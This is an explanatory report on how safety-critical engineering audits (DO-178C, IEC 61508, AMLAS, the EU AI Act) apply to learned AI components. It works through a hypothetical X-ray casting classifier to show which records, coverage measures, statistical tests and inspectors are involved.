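# Auditability and explainability requirements for AI components in regulated engineering

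## What do engineering auditors normally check, and what changes when a component is learned from data?

In regulated engineering, a manufacturer may put a product into service only after people who did not build it have examined the evidence that it is safe. Aircraft, railway signalling, medical devices and much factory machinery fall under such rules. The examiners mostly read requirements, designs, source code, test reports and the documents that link them, and seldom test the product from scratch. An AI component is a part of the product whose behaviour is learned from data instead of programmed. It also comes with many documents, but some of those that auditors rely on most do not exist for it, and others lose their meaning.

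### How safety-related software gets approved

Engineers usually begin by listing the situations in which a product could injure someone. They judge how serious each one is and set an integrity level, a grade that determines how much rigour the software behind each function needs. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) describes this sequence for electronic systems under IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, and related standards. Parts that fail at random, such as relays, are given a maximum permitted probability of failure. Software faults come from design mistakes rather than wear, so developers have to follow prescribed methods for avoiding them, and an independent body checks that they did.

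Civil aviation has an unusually explicit version of this routine. RTCA, a US standards body, published DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, in December 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes the equivalent ED-12C. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, treats DO-178C as an acceptable means of compliance but not the only one (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017). The standard is not law, but it is the typical choice in practice.

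A system safety assessment, which is not part of DO-178C, assigns each piece of software a level based on the worst effect its malfunction could have on the aircraft.

| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Structural coverage the tests must reach |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Statement, decision and modified condition/decision |
| B | Hazardous | Statement and decision |
| C | Major | Statement |
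| D | Minor | None |
| E | No effect on safety | None (no DO-178C objectives apply) |

The level determines which objectives the developer must meet and how much evidence must exist. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists ten tables of objectives and 22 kinds of record, from plans and requirements to problem reports.

Traceability connects these records through documented links, in both directions, between each requirement and the design, data, code and tests that satisfy it. A reviewer can follow the links forwards to confirm that no requirement was dropped, and backwards to find code that no requirement calls for. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) gives the strict form of the principle, in which every line of code traces to a requirement and every requirement to code.

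Under the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), reviewers assess software mainly by sampling. A reviewer might pick one system requirement and trace it through the software requirements, design, source code and object code to the test cases and their results. The reviewer may also interview engineers or watch tests. How closely the FAA reviews a project depends on the software level, the novelty of the design and the applicant's track record. Before a test that counts towards approval, an inspector also carries out a conformity inspection to confirm that the right version of the software came from the controlled library and was installed in the equipment.

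Some checks must be done by someone in the developer's own organisation other than the person who did the work. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study of the reasoning behind DO-178C, lists ten such checks that begin at Level B, besides those on coverage. One is that the source code complies with the detailed requirements.

In the same study, Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the safety case implicit in DO-178C. A safety case, also called an assurance case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. DO-178C contains objectives but no such argument. They found that the implicit argument concerns only correctness, meaning that the software does what its requirements demand. Correct software is safe only if the separate safety process has already put everything that safety needs into those requirements. They also found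 that, for most objectives, neither DO-178C nor its supporting document contains a reason why meeting them is enough. The committee behind the standard largely agreed on the objectives but much less on the reasons for them. This makes it harder to replace an objective with one better suited to a neural network, because there is often no written rationale to work from.

### Structural coverage

Structural coverage, which measures how much of the code's structure the tests exercised, is one of the few objectives with a stated reason. Testers write their tests from the requirements, run them, and then look for code that never ran. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), written for the previous edition, DO-178B, explains why. Tests drawn from requirements can show that software does what it should, but not that it does nothing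 else. Code with no requirement behind it might contain an unintended function, and coverage analysis finds such code.

The three measures in the table differ in how many errors they catch. Suppose a small hand-written program sorts metal castings using measurements of their X-ray images, and rejects a casting if the image contains a dark line longer than 2 mm *or* more than five pores. Statement coverage requires every line of code to run at least once. A single casting with both defects can do that, but the test would pass even if the programmer had typed "and" instead of "or". Decision coverage requires the whole condition to be true in at least one test and false in at least one other. One casting with only a long dark line and one with neither defect are enough, but both tests would pass even if the program ignored pores entirely.

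Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, closes this gap. Testers must show that each condition can change the outcome on its own, which here takes three castings: one with only a crack, one with only pores, and one with neither. For *n* conditions, MC/DC needs at least *n* + 1 tests, while testing every combination needs 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues report avionics code with expressions of 36 or more conditions. Testing every combination of 36 conditions would take about 22 years at 100 tests a second.

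### The casting classifier

Now suppose the foundry replaces that program with a neural network that takes the X-ray image itself as input and accepts or rejects the casting. This hypothetical classifier would not fall under DO-178C, but the standard is still a good yardstick for it because it specifies much of what other industries leave to judgement.

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers *x* from the layer before, computes a weighted sum *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*, and passes the result through a fixed function. The weights *w* and offsets *b* are the network's parameters, and there may be millions of them. Their values are set by training rather than by an engineer. A program feeds the network images that people have labelled "cracked" or "sound", measures the error, adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it, and repeats the process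 many times. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (Bello, Geißler and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual division of the images into three sets: training data to adjust the parameters, validation data to monitor progress and tune settings, and test data, which the network has never seen, to measure the final performance. The developers then freeze the model so that its parameters no longer change in use, and any later change reopens the whole qualification.

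### What breaks

A classifier might be required to reject every casting with a crack longer than 2 mm. In the old program, a reviewer could point to the line of code that does this. The network has no such line because its code multiplies and adds, and the same code would work if the foundry had trained it for a different task, such as grading apples. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* says the DO-178 process breaks down at this point, where requirements no longer flow down to explicit lines of code. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) similarly argues that, in design, the nearest thing to source code is the training process together with the weights, and that the requirements document specifies neither.

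*Fifty Years* also cites randomness as a problem, because some AI systems give different outputs for identical inputs. This is true of a language model that samples its words, but not of the casting classifier, which gives the same result for the same image every time once it is frozen. The problem with the classifier is that a correct result on one image guarantees little about a slightly different one.

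Part of the requirement is now in the data. The network learns what counts as a crack, rather than a scratch or a shadow, from the people who labelled the images. If the labellers disagreed about hairline cracks, or if the training set held no thick-walled castings, the requirement the network learned differs from the written one, and reviewing the written one will not reveal the difference. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) concludes that, under DO-178C, if the trained model itself expresses the detailed requirements, testers cannot show that their tests cover those requirements, and reviewers cannot check them for accuracy, consistency or traceability by reading.

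An auditor can get an error rate in place of the missing link. Suppose the classifier catches all 3,000 cracked castings in its test set. If its true miss rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once *p* reaches 1 in 1,000. So the test supports a claim of fewer than one miss per thousand cracked castings, with 95% confidence, provided the test castings resemble those the foundry will go on to make. Showing that they do requires separate evidence about where the images came from and what they leave out. An audit of a learned component therefore relies heavily on statistical methods, which Hayhurst and colleagues wrote in 2001 work for physical devices but do not apply to software.

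Structural coverage fails for a learned component because it becomes too easy to achieve. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems* quotes an earlier finding that one randomly picked input achieved 100% code coverage of a network. This happens because every image passes through the same loops of multiplication and addition, whatever it shows. An untrained classifier with random weights would score just as well. A developer can therefore meet the coverage objective while learning almost nothing about unintended functions, which the objective is meant to expose. For example, if every cracked casting in the training set carried the stamped number of the same mould, the network may have learned to reject the stamp, and coverage analysis would not reveal this because all the code would still have been executed.

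MC/DC does not solve this problem. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) finds that full MC/DC is either trivial or intractable for a neural network, depending on the fixed function each neuron applies. With tanh, a smooth curve, the code contains no branches to test. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, every neuron contains a branch, so the number of possible branch combinations doubles with each added neuron.

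Researchers have tried to build better measures. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reviews criteria based on what happens inside the network instead of which lines of code run. One adapts MC/DC by requiring tests that show neurons in one layer independently affect each neuron in the next. *Quantitative Projection Coverage* objects that nobody assigned a meaning to individual neurons, whereas a condition in ordinary code describes a situation somebody had in mind. This objection seems hard to answer. The paper proposes measuring coverage of the data instead. For the classifier, that could mean checking whether the test images include long and short cracks in thick and thin walls at each X-ray exposure the foundry uses. A foundry engineer can at least recognise these categories, but the method depends on someone having thought of the right ones.

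Much of the normal audit still works when a component is learned from data. *Toward Certification* concludes that developers can meet many of the 43 verification objectives in DO-178C by ordinary means, and an inspector can confirm as easily as for any other software that the approved weights file is the one installed. Structural coverage and detailed low-level requirements apply only at Level C and above, so a Level D component avoids the most serious problems. Where ordinary methods fall short, aviation bodies have looked to new standards and methods. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) set out what a new standard would have to contain, and the European regulator EASA has developed "learning assurance", planned activities to show that developers have found and corrected errors in data and training.

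### Auditable, explainable, transparent, traceable

Auditors need to distinguish between these terms, which writers on AI often treat as one. Fresz and colleagues, for instance, report their interviewees' views on "transparency or explainability" as a single theme.

A system is auditable if someone other than the developer can check claims about it from records, tests and access. It is explainable if people can learn, in terms they can use, why it gave an output or how it behaves in general. Transparency is how much the developer discloses about how the system was made and how it works, and to whom. Traceability is the set of documented links described above.

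Suppose the foundry has logged everything about the casting classifier: each image and who labelled it, the training code, every version of the weights, and all the test results. An outside engineer can rerun the tests and confirm or refute the claimed miss rate, but nobody at the foundry knows why the classifier rejected a particular casting. The system is auditable, and traceable as far as its data and tests, but it is not explainable.

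The old hand-written program could have the opposite defect. Anyone can read its rule and explain any rejection in a sentence. But an auditor cannot check the claim that the program misses fewer than one crack in a thousand if the foundry kept no record of which castings it used for testing, why the limit is 2 mm, or whether someone changed it last spring.

Transparency is also distinct from the other properties. A supplier that publishes all its classifier's weights is very transparent, but a foundry inspector could not use the weights to understand its decisions. A supplier that discloses nothing to the public can still be auditable if it opens its files to one auditor under a confidentiality agreement. A supplier that keeps flawless trace records but refuses to show them to anyone has traceability without auditability.

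### Four occasions for checking

The word "audit" covers several situations, and the evidence needed depends on which one is meant. In an internal audit, staff from outside the project check whether the team followed the company's own procedures, for example whether two people labelled each X-ray image as the plan required. Regulators may also ask about the findings of such audits. A developer who wants to keep using older DO-178B processes for new software must be able to show the FAA that those processes have no known deficiencies, including any found in internal or external audits, and the agency may ask for proof that the developer has closed each finding.

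A customer audit is based on a contract, which determines what the auditors can see. A pump manufacturer that buys the foundry's castings may send its own engineers to check whether the classifier meets the agreed miss rate. The contract may give them little access if the foundry bought the classifier from someone else.

Certification is a decision by an authority or an independent body that the evidence meets published requirements. It normally happens before the product enters service. For airborne software, the applicant must make the underlying records available to the FAA on request, so it cannot withhold them on grounds of commercial secrecy.

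An investigation works backwards from a failure. If a casting cracks in use, investigators want to know which image of that part the classifier received, which version of the weights it was running, what score it gave, and whether a person overrode it. The test report that satisfied the certifier contains none of this. If the foundry did not store these details when the classifier ran, examining the model later cannot fully replace them.

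## Who inspects an AI component, and what does each inspector need to see?

At least eight kinds of people inspect an AI component or rely on someone else's inspection, and each has a different decision to make. Suppose a foundry bought the casting classifier from the software supplier that developed it, and uses it at an X-ray station to keep cracked housings out of high-pressure pumps. The foundry is the integrator, the company that builds a bought component into its own product or process. The supplier states the classifier's operational domain, the conditions in which it is meant to work, such as certain alloys, wall thicknesses and X-ray settings.

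| Inspector | Decision | When | Question about the classifier | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's safety engineer | Is the design ready for independent review? | Throughout development | What could make it miss a crack, and what happens then? | Hazard analysis; test results by crack size and wall thickness; known failures |
| Supplier's independent reviewer | Accept, accept with conditions, or reject | After requirements, design and installation | Were the requirements right, and did the team follow its plan? | Requirements, labelling instructions, trace links, audit findings |
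| Integrator (the foundry) | Buy it or not, and with which safeguards | Before purchase and at each new version | Does the claimed miss rate hold for our castings? | Operational domain; a trial on the foundry's own castings; change notices |
| Certification authority or notified body | Approve or refuse | Before use and after major changes | Does the claim hold across the whole operational domain? | Safety case; statistical tests; evidence that the data cover the domain |
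| Factory inspector | Allow the work, demand changes or stop it | On a visit or after a complaint | Do people use and check it as the safety case assumes? | Installed version; routine checks with known cracked castings; training records |
| Operator | Pass, recheck or scrap this casting | Within seconds | Where should I look, and can I rely on it here? | A mark on the image; a warning when the image is unusual |
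| Accident investigator | What caused the failure, and what must change? | Weeks or months later | What did it receive and put out, and what did people do next? | Stored image, score, model version, settings and overrides |
| Workers and others exposed | Accept the arrangement, question it or report a problem | Before introduction and whenever a concern arises | What happens to us if it is wrong, and who can stop it? | Plain account of its purpose and limits; a named responsible person |

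### Before the classifier goes into use

The supplier's safety engineer starts earliest, while the training data is still easy to change. The engineer lists what could cause the classifier to miss a crack, such as a new alloy or an ageing X-ray tube, and decides which tests and safeguards each cause needs.

A reviewer from outside the project then checks this work. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), an industry group's guidance on IEC 61508 and its process-industry counterpart IEC 61511, distinguishes two reviews that people often confuse. An audit examines the team's procedures, while an assessment judges whether the system is safe enough, including whether the requirements were complete.

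The guidance lists five times to carry out an assessment: once the safety requirements exist, after design, after installation and final validation, after some experience of operation, and after a modification. The overriding rule is that an assessment must take place before the hazard is present, so plant operators quite often plan only one, just before start-up. The Association advises against this because findings then come too late to prevent wasted work. It also attributes almost half of past serious incidents to errors in specification. Both are reasons to assess a learned component early. The labelling instructions are part of the classifier's specification, and if a reviewer first reads them after training, correcting a mistake means relabelling the images and training again.

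The foundry has less evidence than the supplier's own staff, since it may never see the training data. It can run a trial on its own castings, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) points out that more test data can sometimes make up for a lack of access to the model. But cracked castings are rare, and the foundry may be able to collect only 300. If the classifier catches them all, the arithmetic that gave one miss per thousand for the supplier's 3,000 castings gives about one per hundred. The foundry then has to trust the supplier's lower figure or keep a second check in place until it has more data.

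A certification authority must decide about castings that have not been poured yet. Medical-device regulators make such decisions mainly from performance tests and development documents, without knowing a model's internal decision logic, according to *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence*. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested questions to ask applicants, including whether the validation evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions.

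A notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state designates to check products against EU law, may never see the classifier. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, narrows the meaning of "safety component", one of the routes by which an AI system becomes high-risk. Its recitals exclude AI used only for non-safety aspects of quality control, and the provider determines the intended purpose. A classifier sold to sort castings by surface finish would therefore fall outside the definition. If the provider instead sold it to keep cracked housings out of pressurised pumps, that exclusion would not apply, but the classifier would still have to meet the Act's other conditions to count as high-risk.

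### In the factory

Operators have to act on one output at a time. *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0* (Mević and Krivić, 2026) reports interviews with four engineers at the chipmaker Infineon about models that predict product quality from machine data. The two who keep production running wanted to know what was wrong and where to look. The two who develop new processes wanted to know how confident the model was and what would happen if they changed a setting. None asked for feature attribution, which scores each input's contribution to the output, although engineers in this field already use SHAP, a popular method for computing such scores. The interviews lasted about 15 minutes each, and the participants hardly used AI in their daily work, so they may not have known they could ask for these scores.

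*Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of research on factory work, draws a similar conclusion from a system that monitors workers' fatigue. SHAP identified chest movement and maximum heart rate as the main predictors, but the dashboard showed no instruction that an operator or scheduler could act on. The casting classifier would have the same problem if it gave the operator a list of influential pixels instead of a circle around the suspected crack.

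A useful cue can also change how carefully people look. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes an AI inspection cell on a working assembly line. The cell cut inspection time from 82 to 61 seconds per unit and the number of operators at the station from three to one. Eye tracking showed that operators looked at the component 82% less often. This lightens their visual workload, as the study reports, but it also gives them fewer chances to notice a defect that the AI missed. Some operators in the study were cautious about delegating quality decisions to the AI. If the foundry's safety case counts the operator as a second check, someone has to measure how many of the AI's missed cracks the operator still finds.

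A factory inspector, meaning an official who enforces workplace safety law, can test such assumptions on the spot, for example by sending a casting with a known crack through the station. The 61508 Association says that the simpler machinery standards do not explicitly require a functional safety assessment, but that regulators will still want evidence that managers control the risks.

The people most exposed to a missed crack may work beside the pump and never see the classifier. IEEE P7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, includes them as bystanders in one of its five groups. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) lists these groups as end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Bystanders can ask who is responsible for the classifier's miss rate, even though they cannot check it themselves.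 The Infineon engineers wanted management to decide who was responsible before the classifier was deployed.

### Where the needs conflict

On a line that runs 16 hours a day, an AI component that assesses one casting a minute makes 960 decisions a day. The operator needs a short cue for each one within seconds. An investigator may need the complete record of any one of them a year later. The certifier needs a claim that covers every decision, including future ones.

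Suppose the station shows a heat map, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the image that most influenced a rejection. This may be all the operator needs. The investigator also needs the stored heat map because the operator saw it, but it is only one item in the record. It is weak evidence for the certifier, because even a thousand sensible heat maps of rejected castings reveal little about the cracked castings that the classifier accepts.

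Ward's *Interpretability requirements*, guidance from the University of York, makes a related distinction. Some projects must be able to explain accidents afterwards, perhaps for legal reasons. In others, an accident is unacceptable and people must be able to predict the model's behaviour. *Explainable AI needs formalization* gives examples from medicine and hiring: a regulator may ask whether a person's sex unduly affects a decision, a physician whether a model relies on features with no biological relevance, and a developer which features the model uses at all. The paper concludes that no current explanation method serves all three purposes.

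### Turning needs into requirements

Practitioners find it difficult to write these needs down in a form that a tester can check. Habiba, Mauser and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability*, asked eight practitioners at Daimler Truck to write explainability requirements for a driver-assistance feature that monitors the side of a truck. The participants thought aloud while using established techniques to gather, specify and validate the requirements. They had no shared idea of what an explanation was, and in brainstorming they drifted towards familiar topics such as performance and safety. They were unsure how to make the requirements measurable. During validation they often debated the wording instead of whether an explanation would help anyone, and when they checked the requirements against the law, they struggled with abstract legal terms and had no lawyer to ask.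 They also faced a conflict between transparency and confidentiality. These are early results from one company, with no comparison group writing another kind of requirement, so some of these difficulties may be common to all requirements about human understanding.

The nuclear industry has the same problem of definition. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) finds no detailed, reusable definition of an explainable autonomous system and recommends asking stakeholders each time. The same researchers had earlier shown 16 people scenarios from nuclear work and asked what they would want to know.

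*Explainability as a Compliance Requirement* (Shah, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition from earlier work, in which a system is explainable only with respect to a particular aspect, for a particular audience, in a particular context. The requirement "The classifier shall be explainable" does not specify any of these. A tester can check a requirement that specifies all three, such as "A trained operator, using the mark on the screen, shall find the crack within ten seconds in 95 of 100 test castings."

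Shah and colleagues interviewed ten requirements engineers from aerospace, medical devices and other regulated industries about AI tools that turn written requirements into design diagrams. Nine described the output as opaque. In one case a tool left out a required pause without explanation, and in another the diagrams omitted interactions between a braking system and its controller. Some teams spent weeks checking the results, and one participant's team did not show AI-generated diagrams to outsiders because it could not explain them. Among other improvements, participants wanted source tracing, a link from each part of a diagram to the requirement behind it. A tool could provide this traceability without revealing how its model works. The researchers recruited participants through LinkedIn, and three of the ten had already stopped using the tools, so the proportions may not hold for the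 industries as a whole.

### Who counts as an auditor in AI research

Research on AI auditing often does not discuss the inspector. For *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 on system integration audits, which examine how an AI model works with other components, other systems or its surroundings. At the foundry, such an audit might find that the classifier correctly rejects a casting but the sorting arm moves late and removes the next one.

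The review compares these documents with three conditions from aerospace: an independent external auditor, a systematic process under a standard or certification scheme, and tests at the same level as the fault. All the documents met the third condition because the review selected for it, but most did not meet the first two. Over half specify no auditor role, nearly 75% use an internal approach, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification. Only about a quarter involve outside vendors, which is a serious gap when the model comes from another company.

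About two thirds of the documents are concepts or proposals, so they describe what researchers imagine more than what auditors do. The search, which ended in November 2024, required a form of the word "audit" close to an AI term, so it probably missed much of the safety engineering literature, which tends to call this work "assessment" or "certification". The review is therefore much better evidence about AI audit research than about inspection in regulated plants.

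### Independence and competence

In functional safety, assessors must be more independent when the danger is greater. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* reproduces the scale from IEC 61508, which has four safety integrity levels. An independent person is enough at the lowest level, while the highest requires an independent organisation. At the levels between, the circumstances determine whether a person, a department or an organisation is needed. According to Omron, a maker of automation equipment, an in-house group with separate management and resources can qualify as an independent organisation, while a small firm may have to hire an outsider even to supply an independent person.

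EU law is stricter about notified bodies. The AI Act requires them to be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 31*). They may not help design such systems or offer consultancy that conflicts with their independence, so a notified body could not advise the classifier's supplier and then certify the result. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026) reports that scholars nonetheless object that the Act entrusts assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess.

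*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades independence partly by who pays. The lowest grade is self-review, followed by review by a second team under the same managers, then by an outside firm that the audited company pays. The highest is review by an auditor with enforceable rights of access whom another party appoints and pays. The paper also considers whether the audited company could have altered the evidence undetected. An outside engineer who reads only test logs that the supplier could edit is still relying on the supplier. For audits of leading AI companies, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes disclosure of financial ties, standard terms to stop companies from seeking out a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing.

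Independence is of little use if the auditor cannot recognise a problem. The 61508 Association expects assessors to know auditing, functional safety and the particular work under review well enough to notice what is missing, because the most serious failings tend to lie in areas that nobody addressed. The classifier needs both a foundry engineer, who would notice that the test set contains no thick-walled castings, and a machine-learning specialist, who would notice that the training and test sets contain images of the same castings. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests forming a consortium when one organisation lacks the full range of skills.

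Davis and colleagues note that third-party auditors under FAA certification must complete training in AS9100, the aerospace quality-management standard. Article 31 of the EU AI Act requires notified bodies to have permanent access to staff who know the relevant types of AI system and data. Finding and approving enough notified bodies will take time. Team-NB, the European association of medical-device notified bodies, warned in May 2026 that designation under the Act might not begin until early 2027. The Act's requirements for medical devices apply from 2 August 2028, which would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess the devices.

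## Which records show how a model was built and tested?

A supplier's claim that its classifier misses fewer than one crack in a thousand depends on many earlier steps: deciding what the classifier is for, collecting and labelling images, discarding some of them, training several models, testing one and installing it at the foundry. An error at any step can make the claim wrong, and an auditor who has only the test report will rarely see where the error occurred. The table lists the records in the order in which a team normally creates them.

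| Record | Claim that may be false | What the auditor could find |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and operational domain | "It suits your castings." | The supplier designed it for thinner walls |
| Data requirements | "We had enough data." | Nobody decided what would be enough before collecting it |
| Data sources | "The images come from production." | Half of them are simulated |
| Labelling procedure | "Experts labelled every image." | One trainee labelled most of them, with no second check |
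| Exclusions | "It caught every crack in the test." | The team had removed the blurred images |
| Separation of training and test data | "It had never seen the test castings." | The training set contains other images of the same castings |
| Training code and settings | "This is a typical result." | It is the best of 20 attempts |
| Hash of the final parameters | "This is the model we tested." | The two files differ |
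| Test plan and results by subgroup | "It works for all wall thicknesses." | Only 30 of the cracked test castings had thick walls |
| Deployment version | "The station runs the model as tested." | An engineer compressed the parameters to fit a smaller computer |
| Later changes | "Nothing has changed since approval." | The foundry raised the score needed for a rejection, to reduce scrap |

### Where the false claims hide

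The operational domain matters because the data requirements follow from it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) works through this step for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, as part of EASA's W-shaped process for developing learned components. It derives a finer list of ranges for the neural network from a description of the whole system's operating conditions. An auditor can take one such range, such as wall thickness, and ask how many images cover it.

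*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sorts data requirements under relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. It cites a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure whose training data came 93.6% from men, although hospitals would use it for both sexes. A written requirement on balance would have exposed this before training. Completeness is harder to achieve, because even a classifier of 43 road signs has 16,856 combinations to cover across seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction. A realistic record therefore lists the gaps and explains why the team considers them tolerable.

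Labels deserve as much attention as images. Hawkins and colleagues report a case in which three retinal specialists first settled the labels by majority vote. When the developers had them discuss the labels until they agreed instead, the same model made 30% fewer errors.

Excluding a few images from a test can change its result. Suppose the supplier's classifier caught all 3,000 cracked castings in its test, but the team had first removed 60 blurred images of cracked castings, and the classifier would have missed 15 of those. With those images included, the result is 15 misses in 3,060, or about five per thousand. The team may have had a good reason to remove them, for instance if the station automatically repeats any blurred X-ray. Reviewers can ask about the reason only if the records list the exclusions.

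The training log matters because developers usually train more than one model. A classifier that misses one crack in a thousand has about a 5% chance of catching all 3,000. If the supplier trained 20 such classifiers and their errors were independent, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one got a perfect score. Classifiers trained on the same images tend to make the same mistakes, so the real chance would be lower, but the perfect score is still much weaker evidence than it appears. Testing the chosen model once more, on castings that played no part in choosing it, would fix this.

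A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing a single parameter in a model file changes its hash, and in practice nobody can construct a different file with the same hash. An inspector can compute the hash of the model file at the foundry and compare it with the one in the test report. A match proves that the files are identical, but it doesn't show how well the model works.

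Subgroup results can show weaknesses that an average hides. If the classifier caught all 30 thick-walled cracked castings in the test, that supports only the claim that it misses fewer than about one in ten such castings, however good its overall result. Performance can depend as much on the equipment as on the object being examined. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, which covers products approved in Japan, describes a lung-nodule detector that found 65% of nodules on one manufacturer's scanners and 69% on another's.

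### AMLAS

AMLAS is the University of York's method for building a safety case for a learned component while the component is still in development. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) revises the last of the method's six stages and demonstrates all six on a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car.

| Stage | Main records | In the stop-sign example |
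|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component | Detect a stop sign within 80 m in 95% of video frames |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for the model; evidence that they keep the original intent | A score of at least 0.90 for finding and locating signs, including in fog, rain and glare |
| 3. Data management | Data requirements and their justification; three data sets; a log of how the team made them; validation results | Remove foreign signs from images taken in Germany; add synthetic images of heavy rain |
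| 4. Model learning | The model; a development log; internal test results | Choose among many candidates, weighing missed signs against false alarms |
| 5. Verification | Results on data the developers never saw; a log of how the team kept it from them | Test hard combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light |
| 6. Deployment | Assumptions about hardware and surroundings; integration test plan and results | Repeat the tests after converting the model for the car's computer |

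The conversion in stage 6 stores the parameters with fewer digits, which can make the detector worse. It also changes the file's hash. The auditor therefore needs the hashes of the original and converted files, a record of the conversion, and test results for the file that runs in the car.

Developers never see the verification data, one of the three data sets. The people who collect it have a different aim from the developers, which is to find realistic cases that will make the model fail. Hawkins and colleagues explain that a developer who sees a failing image can always train a model to get that image right without fixing the underlying weakness. The draft Annex 22 to the EU's rules for medicines manufacturing treats test data similarly.

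Each stage ends with an argument template that the team fills in. The templates use Goal Structuring Notation, a standard kind of diagram that splits a claim into narrower claims until each one rests on evidence. The top claim is that the component meets its safety requirements in its stated environment, and it splits into branches for development and deployment. In the development branch, the team must show that the measurable requirements are a fair translation of the original ones and that the model meets them.

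The verification results show that the model meets its requirements. The arguments about data and training join the diagram from the side and give reasons to trust the model and the data behind those results. So if an auditor finds careless labelling, the diagram shows which claims have lost support and which have not.

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied AMLAS independently of York and published the whole safety case. SMIRK is an emergency-braking system that detects pedestrians and runs in a simulator. The safety case contains the 34 pieces of evidence that AMLAS calls for, and it was large even though the team kept the operational domain as small as it could. The team also learned that the formula for choosing among candidate models determines important trade-offs, so everyone has to agree on it beforehand. AMLAS mainly addresses models that learn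 from labelled examples, and *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to systems that learn by trial and reward.

### Tracing one missed crack

Suppose an inspector finds a 3 mm crack in a pump housing with a 35 mm thick wall. The casting classifier accepted the housing, although the written requirement is to reject any casting with a crack longer than 2 mm. The inspector works back from the station to find out why.

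The hash of the installed file matches the approved deployment version. The supplier then runs the originally tested model on the same X-ray image, and it also accepts the casting, which rules out the deployment as the reason the casting was accepted. If the supplier's copy had rejected the casting, the inspector would have checked how the model was converted or how the station prepares images.

The requirement is also sound. The operational domain covers walls from 10 to 50 mm, so the foundry was entitled to use the classifier here, and the 2 mm limit applies to the whole range.

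The data requirements call for at least 200 cracked castings in each 10 mm band of wall thickness. For walls of 30 to 40 mm, the data log lists 230 images labelled "cracked" and 900 labelled "sound". The supplier appears from the log to have collected enough.

A foundry engineer rechecks the 900 "sound" images and finds cracks in 70 of them. The labellers had used the default contrast setting on their screens, as instructed, which makes faint cracks in thick walls almost invisible. The tests did not reveal the problem because the test images were labelled under the same instructions. Whenever the classifier accepted a cracked casting labelled "sound", the test counted it as a success.

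Incorrect labels now seem the most likely reason the network missed this crack, but a network trained on correct labels might have missed it too. To check, the supplier trains ten models on the original labels and ten on corrected ones, keeping all other settings as logged. It tests all 20 on this casting and on others with faint cracks in thick walls. If most of the models trained on corrected labels reject these castings and most of the others accept them, the incorrect labels caused the miss. If both groups accept them, the inspector examines the training itself. The inspector might find in the log, for example, that the developers shrank the images so far that a faint crack disappeared.

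### Why retraining gives a different model

The supplier trains ten models of each kind because a single model would prove little about its kind. Training normally starts from random parameter values and uses the images in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. Paterson and colleagues note that each of their candidate models is distinct.

Developers can record the seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, and use it again. Retraining with the same seed may still produce different parameters, because graphics processors divide long sums among many units working in parallel, and the order in which the partial results are added can vary. Computers round after each step, so the order can change the total. In the single-precision arithmetic common in training, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 disappears in rounding,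 while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Real differences are usually far smaller, but they can grow because each training step builds on the one before. Some software can keep the order the same, though it runs more slowly, and a different processor or library version may still change the result.

An outside engineer can rerun the tests on the frozen model file, so an auditor rarely needs to reproduce identical parameters. The engineer can also retrain the model several times from the records to get a range of miss rates. If the supplier's model performs far better than all the retrained ones, the auditor should suspect that the records omit something, such as extra data or test images in the training set.

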